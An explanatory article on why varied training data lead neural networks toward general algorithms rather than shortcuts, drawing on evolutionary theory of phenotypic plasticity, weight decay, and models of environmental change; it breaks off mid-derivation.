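# When Varied Training Makes Neural Networks Learn General Algorithms Instead of Shortcuts

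## What are general algorithms, shortcuts and plasticity?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network gives the desired outputs on a collection of examples, the training data. The network may succeed on these examples by memorizing the answer to each one. It may instead follow a shortcut, a rule that works on most or all training examples because of a correlation that fails elsewhere. Or it may run a general algorithm, a procedure that also gives correct answers on inputs, tasks or environments that were not in training.

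Variation in the training data seems to affect whether a network learns a general algorithm or a shortcut. *How variability shapes learning and generalization* (Raviv, Lupyan and Green, 2022) reports that, across many fields, more varied input tends to make early learning harder and later performance more general. Evolutionary biologists study a similar competition between organisms with fixed traits and organisms that adjust to conditions. Their theory predicts how much variation is needed to favor flexibility, how fast that variation must come, and what disadvantages flexibility brings. Some of these predictions carry over to networks.

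### One table, three ways to complete it

Addition modulo 7 uses the numbers 0 to 6 and starts again at 0 after 6, so 5 + 4 gives 2. The full addition table has 49 cells. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on tables like this, most of them with 97 numbers. Grokking is their word for generalization that appears long after a network has fitted its training data. They gave the network some of the cells and tested it on the blanks, "much like solving a Sudoku puzzle". The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 3 comes after 2.

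Suppose the training data consist of 20 of the 28 cells in the table whose ordinary sum is 6 or less. A lookup table with those 20 answers fits the data perfectly but contains nothing about the other 29 cells. A shortcut that counts up from the first number by the second, but stops at 6, fits equally well because no training sum goes past 6. It is right on all 28 cells of that region and wrong on the remaining 21. For example, it gives 6 for 5 + 4, where the correct answer is 2. The general algorithm, which counts up the same way but starts again at 0 after 6, is right on all 49 cells.

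A counterexample is a training example or environment on which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. The cell 5 + 4 = 2 would be one, but the 20 training cells include none. Trained networks are usually tested on held-out examples from the same source as the training data, here the eight spare cells of the region. That test would not distinguish the shortcut from the general algorithm, because both would get all eight right.

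Real networks don't fit these categories exactly. A lookup table has no output for an input it hasn't stored, but a network always outputs something. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks, each from different random starting weights, to memorize the same images with the same random labels. The networks' predictions matched almost perfectly on the training images. On new images, their predictions became confident but differed between networks, whereas the predictions of 20 networks trained on the true labels largely matched. The networks also did not store each image independently. When the training set was larger, they needed fewer passes over each image to memorize it, even though the labels had no common structure.

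General algorithms also come in more than one form. To add modulo 7, one method places the seven numbers around a circle, about 51.4 degrees apart, and adds their angles. For 5 + 4, it adds 257.1 and 205.7 degrees and subtracts a full turn, which gives 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that some networks trained on modular addition use this "clock" method while others use a different one, and that the method learned switches sharply as the network's width and other settings vary. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a single network can contain both. "General algorithm" therefore describes the range of inputs a procedure answers correctly, whatever its mechanism.

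### How training arrives at a solution

Training starts from random weights. For each example the network assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. Even odds over seven answers give a loss of about 1.95; 99% on the right answer gives 0.01. The average over the training data is the training loss, L. Gradient descent computes how L changes with each weight w and moves the weight a small step downhill:

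w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, and training takes thousands or millions of steps.

The training loss does not depend on the blank cells. There are 7²⁹ ways to fill them, about 3 × 10²⁴, all consistent with the 20 training cells. The lookup table, the shortcut and the general algorithm can all bring the training loss close to zero. When the loss is that low, the slopes that drive learning are also close to zero.

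D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution (the probabilities with which different examples, tasks or environments appear during training). They compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. They found the problem in production-grade systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records. Changing an arbitrary choice such as the random seed did not affect ordinary test scores, but it changed performance on tests of behaviour in practical use.

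In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. One accepts any string with as many opening as closing parentheses, and the other also requires the parentheses to nest properly. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings similar to the training data. The researchers then tested strings such as ")(", which has equal counts but does not nest. Some networks applied the counting rule, some applied the nesting rule, and a small group classified strings by their first symbol alone. No one-layer network learned nesting. Among deeper networks, the rule learned depended on the training settings and the random seed.

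Chance can also determine whether a network learns a rule or memorizes. In an experiment with scarce data in *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026), two of three runs with the same settings learned the rule, while the third did not and memorized more.

The training procedure can tilt the outcome as well, and weight decay is the lever that matters most here. It is a training rule that continually shrinks the weights and so puts a price on large ones. In its original form it adds a penalty to the loss, λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, which changes the update to

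w ← (1 − ηλ) · w − η · ∂L/∂w

Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, works out the effect of weight decay on a single weight w. Let the loss be (a/2)(w − c)², where c is the best value and a sets how steeply the loss rises away from it. With weight decay of strength λ, w settles at ac/(a + λ). When λ = 0.1, w settles at 99% of c if a is 10, and at half of c if a is 0.1. If a is zero, the training loss does not depend on w, and w shrinks to zero. Between two solutions with the same training loss, weight decay favours the one with smaller weights.

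Whether weight decay favors the general rule depends on the network. Power and colleagues found that it more than halved the data their networks needed to generalize, compared with most other interventions. But in the parentheses experiment, it pushed one-layer and three-layer networks toward counting and two-layer networks toward nesting.

Another reason for care in applying results from small experiments to large models is that the two often use weight decay differently. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that large-scale training often passes over its data only once, and that weight decay then serves mainly to keep the optimization stable. Language models usually use λ = 0.1, whereas Power and colleagues mostly used λ = 1 and trained their networks on the same tables many times.

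### Phenotypic plasticity and the proposed correspondence

Phenotypic plasticity is the ability of one genotype to produce different traits in different environments. The water flea *Daphnia* grows a helmet and a tail spine when it detects chemical traces of predators, but a genetically identical animal in safe water does not. *Spatial and temporal heterogeneity alter the cost of plasticity in Pristionchus pacificus* contrasts a plastic genotype of this kind with a fixed one that builds the defence whether or not predators are present. *Condition dependence and the paradox of missing plasticity costs* observes that no organism is completely plastic despite the apparent advantage, which suggests that plasticity has costs or limits. *Characterization, costs, cues and future perspectives of phenotypic plasticity* (Schneider, 2022) separates the cost of a trait from the cost of being able to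 switch it on or off. Any water flea that grows a helmet bears the first cost, but only a plastic one needs the machinery to detect predators and switch the helmet on.

*An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) applies this idea to neural networks. A transformer's fixed weights and its prompt together determine its output, just as an animal's fixed genotype and an environmental cue together determine its form. The flexible strategy is in-context learning, in which the model uses information in the prompt to adapt to a task without changing its weights. The fixed strategy is in-weights learning, in which training stores the answer or the task in the weights.

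The modular table can show both. If the rule is a + b + k, modulo 7, where k differs from one occasion to the next, a network that has stored the table for k = 0 resembles an animal with a fixed trait. Another network might infer from a solved example in its prompt, 2 + 2 = 5, that k is 1 and use that value in the next sum. The solved example is the cue, and cue reliability is how accurately information available now indicates the right response now. Environmental stability is how likely the right response, here the value of k, is to stay the same from one generation or training step to the next.

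*How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) compares generalization in machine learning with evolvability, the capacity of a lineage to produce well-suited variants in later environments. In this comparison, a cost on the connections between genes corresponds to weight decay, and evolution's "quick fixes", which help at first but limit later adaptation, correspond to overfitting. Because the comparison is about lineages, it bears only indirectly on plasticity within a single organism.

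The table combines the two schemes and extends them to general algorithms of every kind.

| Evolution | Neural network | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype | Weights | Evolution acts on a population; training usually adjusts one set of weights |
| Mutation and selection | Gradient descent | Mutations arise without regard to their usefulness; gradient steps go downhill |
| Environment | Training task | One training step can mix many tasks |
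| Cue | Input or prompt | Even a lookup table gives different outputs for different inputs |
| Fixed trait | Memorized answer or stored task | A stored task can itself be a rule, such as addition with k = 0 |
| Quick fix | Shortcut | A quick fix limits later evolution; a shortcut fails on new inputs |
| Flexible response | General algorithm | A general algorithm may compute a rule that never changes |
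| Maintenance cost: keeping sensors and switches | Maintenance cost: weights that weight decay keeps shrinking | Without weight decay this cost may be close to zero |
| Acquisition cost: generations needed to evolve the response | Acquisition cost: time and data needed to find the algorithm | Designers can change a network's starting point and architecture |

This is an analogy, and only experiments on networks can show how far it holds. *Evolutionary Connectionism* makes the strong claim that learning and evolution share specific organizing principles. *Computational Modelling of Plasticity-Led Evolution* (2022) argues that machine learning has no counterpart to cryptic genetic variation, the inherited differences that stay hidden until the environment changes, because training tends to eliminate weights that do not improve performance. The 270 parentheses networks weaken that objection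 because they behaved alike on familiar strings but differed on unfamiliar ones, which is close to cryptic variation.

Ku and colleagues found a more serious mismatch in one of their experiments. Evolutionary theory predicts that a flexible response will disappear once the environment stops changing if maintaining it is a disadvantage. Yet with perfectly reliable cues, their transformer kept using its prompt. Either maintaining flexibility put the network at almost no disadvantage, or the fixed alternative was too hard to learn.

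### Three things called variation

"Variation" is ambiguous in this field. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *The role of variability*, Raviv and colleagues reviewed more than 150 studies and found that "variability" referred to at least four different things, including the number of different examples and the schedule of practice. For networks, it helps to distinguish between more examples of one task, more tasks, and change over time.

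Adding more examples of one task means keeping k at 0 and training on more of the 49 cells. The effect depends on which cells are added. The shortcut fits all 28 cells without wrap-around, so training on them doesn't rule it out, but a single cell with wrap-around contradicts it. Even training on nearly the whole table doesn't guarantee generalization. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks of Power and colleagues memorized the training examples but failed to generalize within the training budget, even with up to 95% of the table.

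Training on more tasks means training on tables for several values of k. Storing the tables takes 49 answers each, or 343 for all seven values of k, but a procedure that reads k from the prompt doesn't have to grow with the number of tables.

Change over time means that k is 0 for a while, then 3, then something else. When k switches, all 49 stored answers become wrong at once. A network could train on the same seven tables either mixed together or one after another, so that only the order of the examples differs. Kouvaris and colleagues varied this factor separately in their simulated evolution by keeping the same three target forms and changing the number of generations between switches.

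### Loss of plasticity is something else

Machine-learning researchers also use the word "plasticity" to mean a network's ability to learn from further training. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to distinguish two kinds of picture. Early on, the networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a simple linear network, or worse, because they had become bad at learning new tasks. This problem is separate from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses its ability to do old tasks.

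Language models can also lose plasticity. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models on eight languages in rotation and, after each round, measured how efficiently a copy of the model could learn Vietnamese. Models of every size they tried, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, eventually learned it less efficiently, and the decline began sooner in smaller models. They also found signs of plasticity loss when the mix of languages stayed constant.

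Phenotypic plasticity corresponds to a network changing its output while its weights stay fixed. Loss of plasticity concerns how well the weights can still change, which is closer to evolvability. A network with frozen weights that reads k from its prompt can adjust its output without using any ability to change its weights.

If a network trained on changing tasks never finds a general algorithm, the tasks may have changed at the wrong speed, or the network may have lost plasticity, the ability to keep learning. The second explanation is more likely when tasks switch abruptly, since *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that networks lose less plasticity when tasks change gradually. Dohare and colleagues found that a penalty on large weights often preserved the ability to learn, and Han and colleagues found that language models trained with more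 weight decay than usual learned new tasks better afterwards. An experimenter who increases weight decay to discourage memorization may therefore also be preserving the network's plasticity.

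## When does evolution favour flexible organisms over fixed ones?

A flexible organism can match its traits to its surroundings more often than a fixed one, but it needs information about those surroundings, and the ability to adjust may reduce its fitness. Biologists worked out much of the theory of this trade-off around 1990. Nancy Moran (1992) modelled genotypes that can develop either of two forms, to find how common each environment must be, and how accurately the organism must recognise it, before such a genotype displaces those that always develop the same form. David Stephens studied how useful information is to an animal (1989) and when learning is advantageous (1991). Thomas DeWitt, Andrew Sih and David Sloan Wilson (1998) later classified the obstacles to perfect plasticity as costs or limits.

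### Costs and limits

Scheiner and Holt (2012), in *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. X. Variation versus uncertainty*, distinguish the costs of plasticity from its limits. A cost reduces an organism's fitness, roughly its expected number of offspring, even when its trait is exactly right for the conditions, while a limit keeps the organism from developing the right trait, even if plasticity itself has no cost. DeWitt, Sih and Wilson described five costs. The table illustrates these and three limits for the water flea and its helmet.

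| Obstacle | Kind | What it would mean for the water flea |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Cost | It keeps up sensors and genetic switches, even if no predator ever comes |
| Production | Cost | Growing the helmet on demand takes more than a fixed genotype spends on the same helmet |
| Information gathering | Cost | It spends time or energy sampling the water |
| Developmental instability | Cost | Its body develops less precisely |
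| Genetic side effects | Cost | The genes behind the switch harm other traits |
| Unreliable cue | Limit | The chemical trace is present without the predator, or the reverse |
| Delay | Limit | The predator arrives before the helmet has grown |
| Narrow range | Limit | It can't grow as large a helmet as a specialist |

*Divergence in rates of phenotypic plasticity among ectotherms* explains that an organism incurs maintenance costs at a constant rate whatever the conditions, but incurs production costs only when something triggers the response.

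Flexibility can harm an organism when the cue it responds to is unreliable. Freshwater snails change the shape of their shells when they detect sunfish, but Langerhans and DeWitt (2002) found that they react to all sunfish alike, including species that don't eat snails. Around those species, the altered shell has drawbacks for the snails and no benefit.

*Compensatory Development and Costs of Plasticity* reports an argument by Auld and colleagues that most of the proposed costs and limits of plasticity reduce to the cost of having the wrong trait and the cost of being able to change. A simple model therefore needs only one number for each of these two costs.

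### A break-even rule

Suppose an organism is in environment A with probability p and in environment B with probability 1 − p. It gets a payoff of 1 if its trait matches the environment and 0 if it doesn't. The best fixed organism always grows the trait for the more common environment, so its average payoff is the larger of p and 1 − p.

A flexible organism follows a cue that is right with probability r in either environment, and pays a cost c for the ability. Its average payoff is

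p · r + (1 − p) · r − c = r − c

Flexibility therefore wins when

r − c > max(p, 1 − p)

Suppose a cue is right 95% of the time and being flexible lowers an organism's score by 0.1, so the flexible organism scores 0.85 on average. The fixed organism does better if A occurs 90% of the time, because it scores 0.90, but it scores only 0.70 if A occurs 70% of the time. The two do equally well when the more common environment occurs 85% of the time.

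A cue can be useless even if it takes no effort to detect and is usually right. Suppose the cue is right 85% of the time (r = 0.85) and 900 of 1,000 organisms live in environment A (p = 0.9). The signal for B reaches 85 of the 100 organisms in B and, by mistake, 135 of the 900 in A. An organism that receives it is therefore more likely to be in A, and does better to ignore it. Stephens's work on the value of information likewise holds that a cue is useful only if it can improve on what the animal would have done without it. Fawcett and Frankenhuis (2015), in *Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development*, accordingly argue that plasticity requires an organism to be uncertain about its environment and to receive cues that reduce that uncertainty.

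The timing of the cost matters too. In the example with r = 0.95 and p = 0.9, suppose the 0.1 is a production cost, which applies only when the organism grows the trait for B. It does so correctly in 9.5% of cases and by mistake in 4.5%, or 14% in total, so the average cost falls to 0.014. The flexible organism then earns 0.936, more than the fixed one. A constant maintenance cost is therefore a much greater obstacle to a rarely used ability than a production cost of the same size.

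The rule leaves out organisms with a compromise trait that works fairly well in both environments. Miras (2024), in *Exploring the costs of phenotypic plasticity for evolvable digital organisms*, evolved simulated robots that had to travel in one direction for 30 seconds and then in another. Plastic robots could change their bodies or control networks in response to a signal that indicated the direction, while non-plastic robots could not. When the directions were right and left, the plastic robots did far better, and the others barely moved. When the directions were right and down, the two groups reached similar speeds, because the non-plastic robots could travel diagonally and make progress in both directions.

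A perfect diagonal covers about 71% of the distance in each direction, so a perfect switch should still have done better. The signal was always correct, and there was no fitness penalty for receiving it or for maintaining or using plasticity. Miras suspects genetic side effects, in which changing a gene to improve one response damages the other, but adds that the experiment doesn't exclude other causes.

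### Change between generations

Biologists call an environment fine-grained if it changes within one lifetime and coarse-grained if it changes only between generations. Stephens argued in 1991 that learning is most useful when conditions differ between generations but hold steady within a lifetime, because early experience then predicts later conditions. Scheiner (2013), in *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XII. Temporal and spatial heterogeneity*, reached a similar result by simulating organisms whose traits are fixed once they have developed. Change between generations favoured plasticity, but change between an organism's development and selection could make its cues unreliable. For example, if spring snowmelt determines a plant's form but late-summer rain determines whether it survives, plasticity helps only to the extent that the snowmelt predicts the rain.

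Change between generations also alters how payoffs combine. If some members of a lineage live in A while others live in B, the lineage grows by the average of their payoffs. If the whole lineage lives in A one year and in B another, its growth is the product of the yearly payoffs, and one very bad year can undo many good ones. The right measure is then the geometric mean, which is the product of n yearly payoffs raised to the power 1/n.

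With a mismatch payoff of 0, a fixed lineage would die out the first time the rarer environment occurred. The table instead uses a mismatch payoff of 0.2, still with p = 0.9, r = 0.95 and c = 0.1. In 20 typical generations, the rarer environment occurs twice. The table gives the size of each lineage after these generations, relative to a lineage with a payoff of 1 in every generation.

| Lineage | Average payoff | Relative size after 20 generations |
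|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.92 | 0.040 |
| Flexible, each individual misreads the cue independently | 0.86 | 0.049 |
| Flexible, the whole generation misreads the cue together, once in 20 | 0.86 | 0.014 |

The fixed lineage has the highest average payoff but ends up smaller than the flexible lineage whose members err independently. In that flexible lineage, 5% of members are wrong every year, so no single year is disastrous. The advantage disappears when all members err together. Draghi (2023) argues that such shared mistakes can make plasticity reduce fitness even when cues are informative. This can prevent plasticity from evolving if the first plastic mutants use only moderately reliable cues.

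Some lineages avoid disastrous years in another way, called bet-hedging. They accept a lower average payoff in exchange for a steadier one, for example by producing several kinds of offspring. Fawcett and Frankenhuis expect bet-hedging where organisms cannot anticipate conditions. They also describe a model in which the best parents hedged by producing some plastic offspring and some fixed ones.

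### From plastic to fixed

If conditions become stable, a fixed trait may replace a flexible one. In genetic assimilation, a trait that at first appears only in response to an environmental trigger comes to develop without it. In the classic demonstration, from 1953, Conrad Waddington exposed fruit-fly pupae to 40 °C for four hours, and some grew into adults that lacked a small cross-vein in the wing. He bred from the flies that responded and repeated the treatment in each generation. After about 14 generations, a few unheated flies also lacked the vein, and he bred these to produce lines in which nearly all flies lacked it at ordinary temperatures.

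The usual explanation is that many genes affect how close a fly is to losing the vein, and heat makes some flies lose it. Breeding from those flies brings together the gene variants that made them susceptible, until their descendants lose the vein without heat. Waddington selected flies for losing the vein, not for being inflexible, so the experiment shows that a plastic trait can become fixed but not that plasticity reduced fitness.

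Models of genetic assimilation often explicitly penalise plasticity. In *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XV. Genetic assimilation, the Baldwin effect*, survival falls as the summed effect of the plasticity genes departs from zero, even in environments where those genes aren't used. The logarithm of survival falls with the square of that sum, a penalty similar in form to the one weight decay puts on a network's weights.

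A flexible response can also disappear even when having it does no harm. *Phenotypic plasticity explains apparent reverse evolution of fat synthesis in parasitic wasps* describes simulated gene networks that could switch fat production on and off according to the diet. When the networks evolved only on a high-fat diet, they kept responding correctly to it, but accumulating mutations quickly degraded the switch. Training a neural network has no close counterpart to this random damage, which may be one reason the transformers of Ku and colleagues kept using their prompts after the prompts were no longer necessary.

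Populations can also evolve from fixed to flexible. Scheiner and Holt simulated populations spread along a gradient of 50 habitats, with some genes that responded to the environment and some that did not. The populations typically evolved a different fixed trait in each habitat first, and plasticity later replaced these fixed differences. They took about 7,500 generations to reach equilibrium with ten genes and about 15,000 with two. A population may therefore lack plasticity only because it hasn't had enough time to evolve it.

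### Variability selection

In the 1990s the palaeoanthropologist Richard Potts applied similar reasoning to human origins. According to his variability selection hypothesis, increasingly variable environments favour versatile behaviour over adaptation to any one habitat. The climate of eastern and southern Africa became more variable over the past seven million years, and upright walking and complex social behaviour emerged during periods of pronounced variability, though this match in timing can't show that variability caused them.

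*Testing the Variability Selection Hypothesis* (Borg and Channon, 2012) tested the idea in a simulation. Each of 100 individuals was a string of 100 bits, and its fitness was the number of bits that matched a target string representing the environment. Some populations changed only through mutation and inheritance. In others, individuals could also learn by flipping their own bits at random, copying bits from a fitter individual, or both. The rates of learning also evolved.

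When each target bit flipped about once per generation, populations without learning matched about 50 bits, no better than chance. Every kind of learning did better. Copying also did well when the target never changed, so variability was enough to favour learning in this model but wasn't necessary.

Borg and Channon then made extinction possible by killing any individual that matched fewer than half the bits and ending a run when ten or fewer individuals remained. Populations without learning all survived if each bit changed at most once every ten generations, and all died out if it changed once per generation. When the rate of change rose gradually to once per generation, every population that learned only by trial and error survived. All the others died out, including those that could both copy and learn by trial and error, possibly because copying had left them too uniform. Only half of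 the trial-and-error populations survived when they faced the fastest change from the start, so a gradual rise seems to have given learning time to evolve.

These results support Potts for individual learning, but under conditions that favoured learning. Learning carried no penalty, and an individual whose fitness fell after learning got its previous string back. In the break-even rule, this corresponds to c = 0 and very good information about whether a change had helped.

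### Evidence from living populations

Soapberry bugs fit the theory well. Fawcett and Frankenhuis describe a study by Carroll and Corneli of how long males guard their mates, which benefits them more when females are scarce. In Oklahoma, the ratio of males to females varies unpredictably between generations, and males adjust their guarding to the ratio they have experienced. In Florida, the ratio is more stable, and males guard for a fixed time even when an experimenter varies the ratio. The comparison involves only two regions, which may differ in other ways.

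Experimental evolution gives researchers more control, but its results are less clear-cut. In *Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation*, Vinton, Ibbott and colleagues (2025) kept nine populations of fruit flies for 11 generations. Three lived at a constant 27 °C. Three went through the same cycle between 21 and 33 °C every day. The last three experienced the same eight daily temperatures, but in an order the researchers reshuffled each week. The team measured survival and egg-laying at five temperatures from 23 to 31 °C. They tested some flies directly and others after two generations at 27 °C, which removes the effects of the parents' environment and leaves the genetic differences.

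In all three groups, survival and egg-laying changed with temperature in the same way, and only the overall levels differed. If predictable change selected for plasticity, the flies from the predictable daily cycle should have evolved a different response to temperature. After ten generations and a spell at 27 °C, these flies lived longer than the other two groups. Flies from the reshuffled cycle had a 21% higher risk of death than the constant group when tested directly, and laid about a quarter fewer eggs after the spell at 27 °C.

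However, the experiment is a weak test of the break-even rule. The temperature changed 112 times in each two-week generation, so every fly in the variable groups experienced the full range of temperatures, and each generation faced much the same mixture as the last. The "random" order also repeated daily for a week, which made it fairly predictable in the short run. Finally, the experiment lasted only 11 generations, while plasticity took thousands to evolve in Scheiner and Holt's simulations.

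Earlier experiments gave mixed results. Vinton and colleagues mention one in which the alga *Dunaliella salina* evolved less plasticity under unpredictable conditions, as the theory predicts for unreliable cues, and one in which the plasticity of another fruit fly, *Drosophila simulans*, did not change. Scheiner judged in 2013 that nobody had yet done a strong test of the theory, one that compares precise numerical predictions with data. Simulations can vary the speed of change far more freely than experiments on living populations.

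### The missing costs

The theory has had most trouble with c. To measure it, researchers raise the same set of genotypes in two environments and fit an equation of the form

fitness in environment 1 = β₀ + β₁ · (trait in environment 1) + β₂ · (plasticity)

If plasticity itself reduces fitness, β₂ should be negative. Of two genotypes with the same trait value in environment 1, the more plastic one should then have fewer offspring.

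Evolution does not usually favour flexible organisms over fixed ones. *Phenotypic Plasticity in Arabidopsis thaliana Is Fitness‐Neutral, and Costs Are Lacking* (Shamsid‐Deen and Whitney, 2026) reviews earlier searches for fitness costs of plasticity. Of 207 analyses in plants, 27 (13%) found a cost. A synthesis of 536 estimates found costs of plasticity no more often than costs of being fixed. *Spatial and temporal heterogeneity alter the cost of plasticity in Pristionchus pacificus* notes that an experiment on the water flea's defensive spine found a negligible cost.

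Shamsid-Deen and Whitney also tested whether flexibility reduces fitness, using 1,008 thale cress plants from 21 genetic lines, grown with and without competitors, fertilizer and caterpillars. They found no significant loss of fitness from flexibility in any of eight traits. Lines whose leaf number responded more to fertilizer even produced more seed when they received none. But each equation was fitted to only about 21 data points, one per line, so they could have missed a moderate loss. For instance, the estimate for flowering time with competitors present was −0.42 standard deviations, yet it was not significant.

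The theory of condition dependence predicts a positive association like the one for leaf number. Condition is the total stock of resources available to an organism. Organisms with more resources may be able to support more plasticity, and they also tend to have more offspring for other reasons. Suppose each extra unit of resources adds 3 to fitness by other routes and supports a unit of plasticity that lowers fitness by 1. The more plastic organisms then have a net fitness advantage of 2, so the equation shows plasticity as a benefit even though it is a cost. *Condition dependence and the paradox of missing plasticity costs* shows that, in general, even after allowing for the trait itself, the cost is visible only if it is larger than the whole advantage of being in good condition. Its second model, in which condition affects the trait but not plasticity, can also explain why costs appear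 more often in stressful environments.

Most experiments also measure fitness within a single generation, whereas the cost of plasticity that matters for evolution builds up over many. In the nematode *Pristionchus pacificus*, a plastic strain laid fewer eggs on the diet that induces its predatory mouth than on another diet, and a fixed strain showed the reverse. A cost of plasticity would produce this pattern, but the diets also differ in nutritional value. When Kalirad and Sommer put the measurements into a model of many competing populations, variation in diet across space and time reduced the plastic strain's disadvantage.

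It is also possible that the fitness costs of plasticity are small. NESCent's *Costs of phenotypic plasticity and adaptation to novel environments*, a working-group project, starts from the observation that these costs are absent more often than expected. Selection may already have removed the forms of plasticity that reduce fitness most, leaving researchers to measure only those that reduce it little.

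Plasticity carried no fitness penalty in Scheiner and Holt's simulations, yet it didn't always evolve. They therefore think limits on its benefits are the main reason it isn't universal. When organisms moved after developing but before selection, plasticity was greatest at intermediate rates of movement. At low rates, a lineage met too few environments to need it, while at high rates, the environment where an organism developed poorly predicted the one where it had to survive.

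If that is right, c is close to zero, and flexibility wins roughly whenever the cue's reliability, r, exceeds the frequency of the more common environment, p. The flexible organism that lost at p = 0.9 and c = 0.1 would then win, 0.95 to 0.90. A fixed trait could persist there only if the cue were right less than 90% of the time, or if the flexible response had not yet evolved.

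## How fast must conditions change before a general solution is kept?

The break-even rule compares flexible and fixed organisms over many environments, but selection acts only in the current one. If conditions change only between generations (a coarse-grained environment), each organism lives in a single environment. A fixed organism with the right trait then does better than a flexible one, because it avoids the fitness loss from maintaining flexibility. Flexible organisms can therefore be at a disadvantage in every generation, even if flexibility would be the better strategy over a thousand generations. *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against* (Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues, 2019) uses simulations to investigate how flexibility can still evolve.

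### The Rago model

Each simulated organism develops a trait P that depends on a cue C from its environment:

P = a + b · C

The slope b measures how plastic the organism is. If b is zero, the trait is always a. Each of the ten environments has its own cue C, and the best trait in each is 6 − 2C. An organism with a = 6 and b = −2 therefore has the best trait in all ten, and would also have it for cues that never occurred during its evolution.

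An organism's score falls by the distance between its trait and the best trait, plus 0.1 for each unit of slope, whether the slope is positive or negative. The general line therefore loses 0.2 in every environment, while a flat line at the current best trait loses nothing until the environment changes.

Rago and colleagues started 1,000 organisms at a = 0 and b = 0, let both numbers mutate slightly at every birth, and changed the environment every K generations. At K = 0.1, each organism met about ten environments in its lifetime and could adjust its trait instantly. The population reached the general line in under 3,000 generations. It also reached the line at K = 1, where each organism met one environment and its offspring met another. At K = 4,000, the population did not reach the line. Its average slope stayed at about zero, and it evolved a new fixed trait after each change, which biologists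 call adaptive tracking. Rago and colleagues calculated that tracking gave lower long-term fitness than plasticity in every setting they used, so a fitness advantage does not explain why the population evolved tracking.

After each slow change, the population first adapted and then lost its flexibility. Suppose it has a flat line at 4, the best trait for a cue of 1, and the cue changes to 2, for which the best trait is 2. Evolution can lower the trait through a or b, and a change in b has twice the effect because the cue multiplies it. If both numbers move in proportion to their effect, a falls to 3.6 and b to −0.8, which gives the right trait and tilts the line towards the general one. But the slope still carries a penalty of 0.08, so selection flattens the line again while holding the trait at 2. The table gives each line's total error over cues of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

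| Stage | a | b | Total error over four cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| After adapting | 3.6 | −0.8 | 4.8 |
| After shedding flexibility | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| General line | 6 | −2 | 0 |

Selection for the tilt is much stronger than selection against it. During adaptation, lowering b by 0.01 brings the trait 0.02 closer to its target and adds a penalty of only 0.001. Once the trait reaches its target, only the penalty remains. If the environment changes before the tilt has disappeared, the population can build on what is left of it in the next environment.

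### Change per environment

Biologists had usually explained such results by lineage selection, in which rival gene variants survive through several environments and the flexible ones do best on average. Rago and colleagues tested whether this competition was necessary by simulating a single genotype, trying one mutation at a time and keeping it only if it raised fitness in the current environment. Plasticity still evolved at K = 0.1 and K = 1, but again not when the environment changed every 40,000 generations.

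They attribute the outcome to how much genetic change builds up in each environment. If so, a population that evolves slowly should keep its flexibility even when the environment also changes slowly. To check, they kept K at 4,000 and made mutations 100 times smaller. The population eventually reached the general line, though it took much longer.

Multiplying K by the typical mutation size gives a crude idea of how far a or b can move in one environment.

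| Simulation | K | Mutation size | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | General line |
| Population | 4,000 | 0.0001 | 0.4 | General line |
| Population | 4,000 | 0.01 | 40 | Tracking |
| Single genotype | 40,000 | 0.00001 | 0.4 | General line |
| Single genotype | 40,000 | 0.01 | 400 | Tracking |

The general line has a slope of −2, which a population that can move only about 0.4 per environment can't remove before conditions change. A population that can move 40 has ample time to do so. These runs don't show where between 0.4 and 40 the outcome changes.

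The rate of change doesn't affect the outcome if flexibility doesn't reduce fitness. Any line that passes through the current best trait is then equally fit, so selection doesn't flatten it, and the rate affects only how long the population takes to find the general line. The same is true if organisms meet several environments in one lifetime, because flexibility then directly increases fitness.

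The model could still apply to real organisms even though biologists rarely find a cost of plasticity. Rago and colleagues point out that unreliable cues have the same effect as a cost, and so does a set of environments that no single line fits exactly. In both cases, the best response overall is not the best one for the current environment.

Kozielska and Weissing (2024), in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, obtained a similar result for another kind of flexibility, learning within a lifetime. Their simulated animals used small neural networks to judge food, and could spend part of a 500-step life learning instead of eating. When the environment changed slightly every 100 generations, learning tended to disappear, and populations did just as well by adapting genetically. When it changed greatly in every generation, animals that couldn't learn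 chose no better than at random, and learning persisted. Where learning persisted, the time animals spent on it hardly depended on how often or how much the environment changed.

### From generations to training steps

In neural network training, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps spent on a task plays the role of genetic change per environment. A single weight w is enough to show the effect. Suppose one task has the loss ½(w − 1)² and another has ½(w + 1)², so that they pull w towards 1 and −1. Each step closes a fraction η of the remaining distance, and after n steps a fraction q = (1 − η)ⁿ is left. If training alternates between the tasks for long enough, w swings between s and −s, where

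s = (1 − q) / (1 + q)

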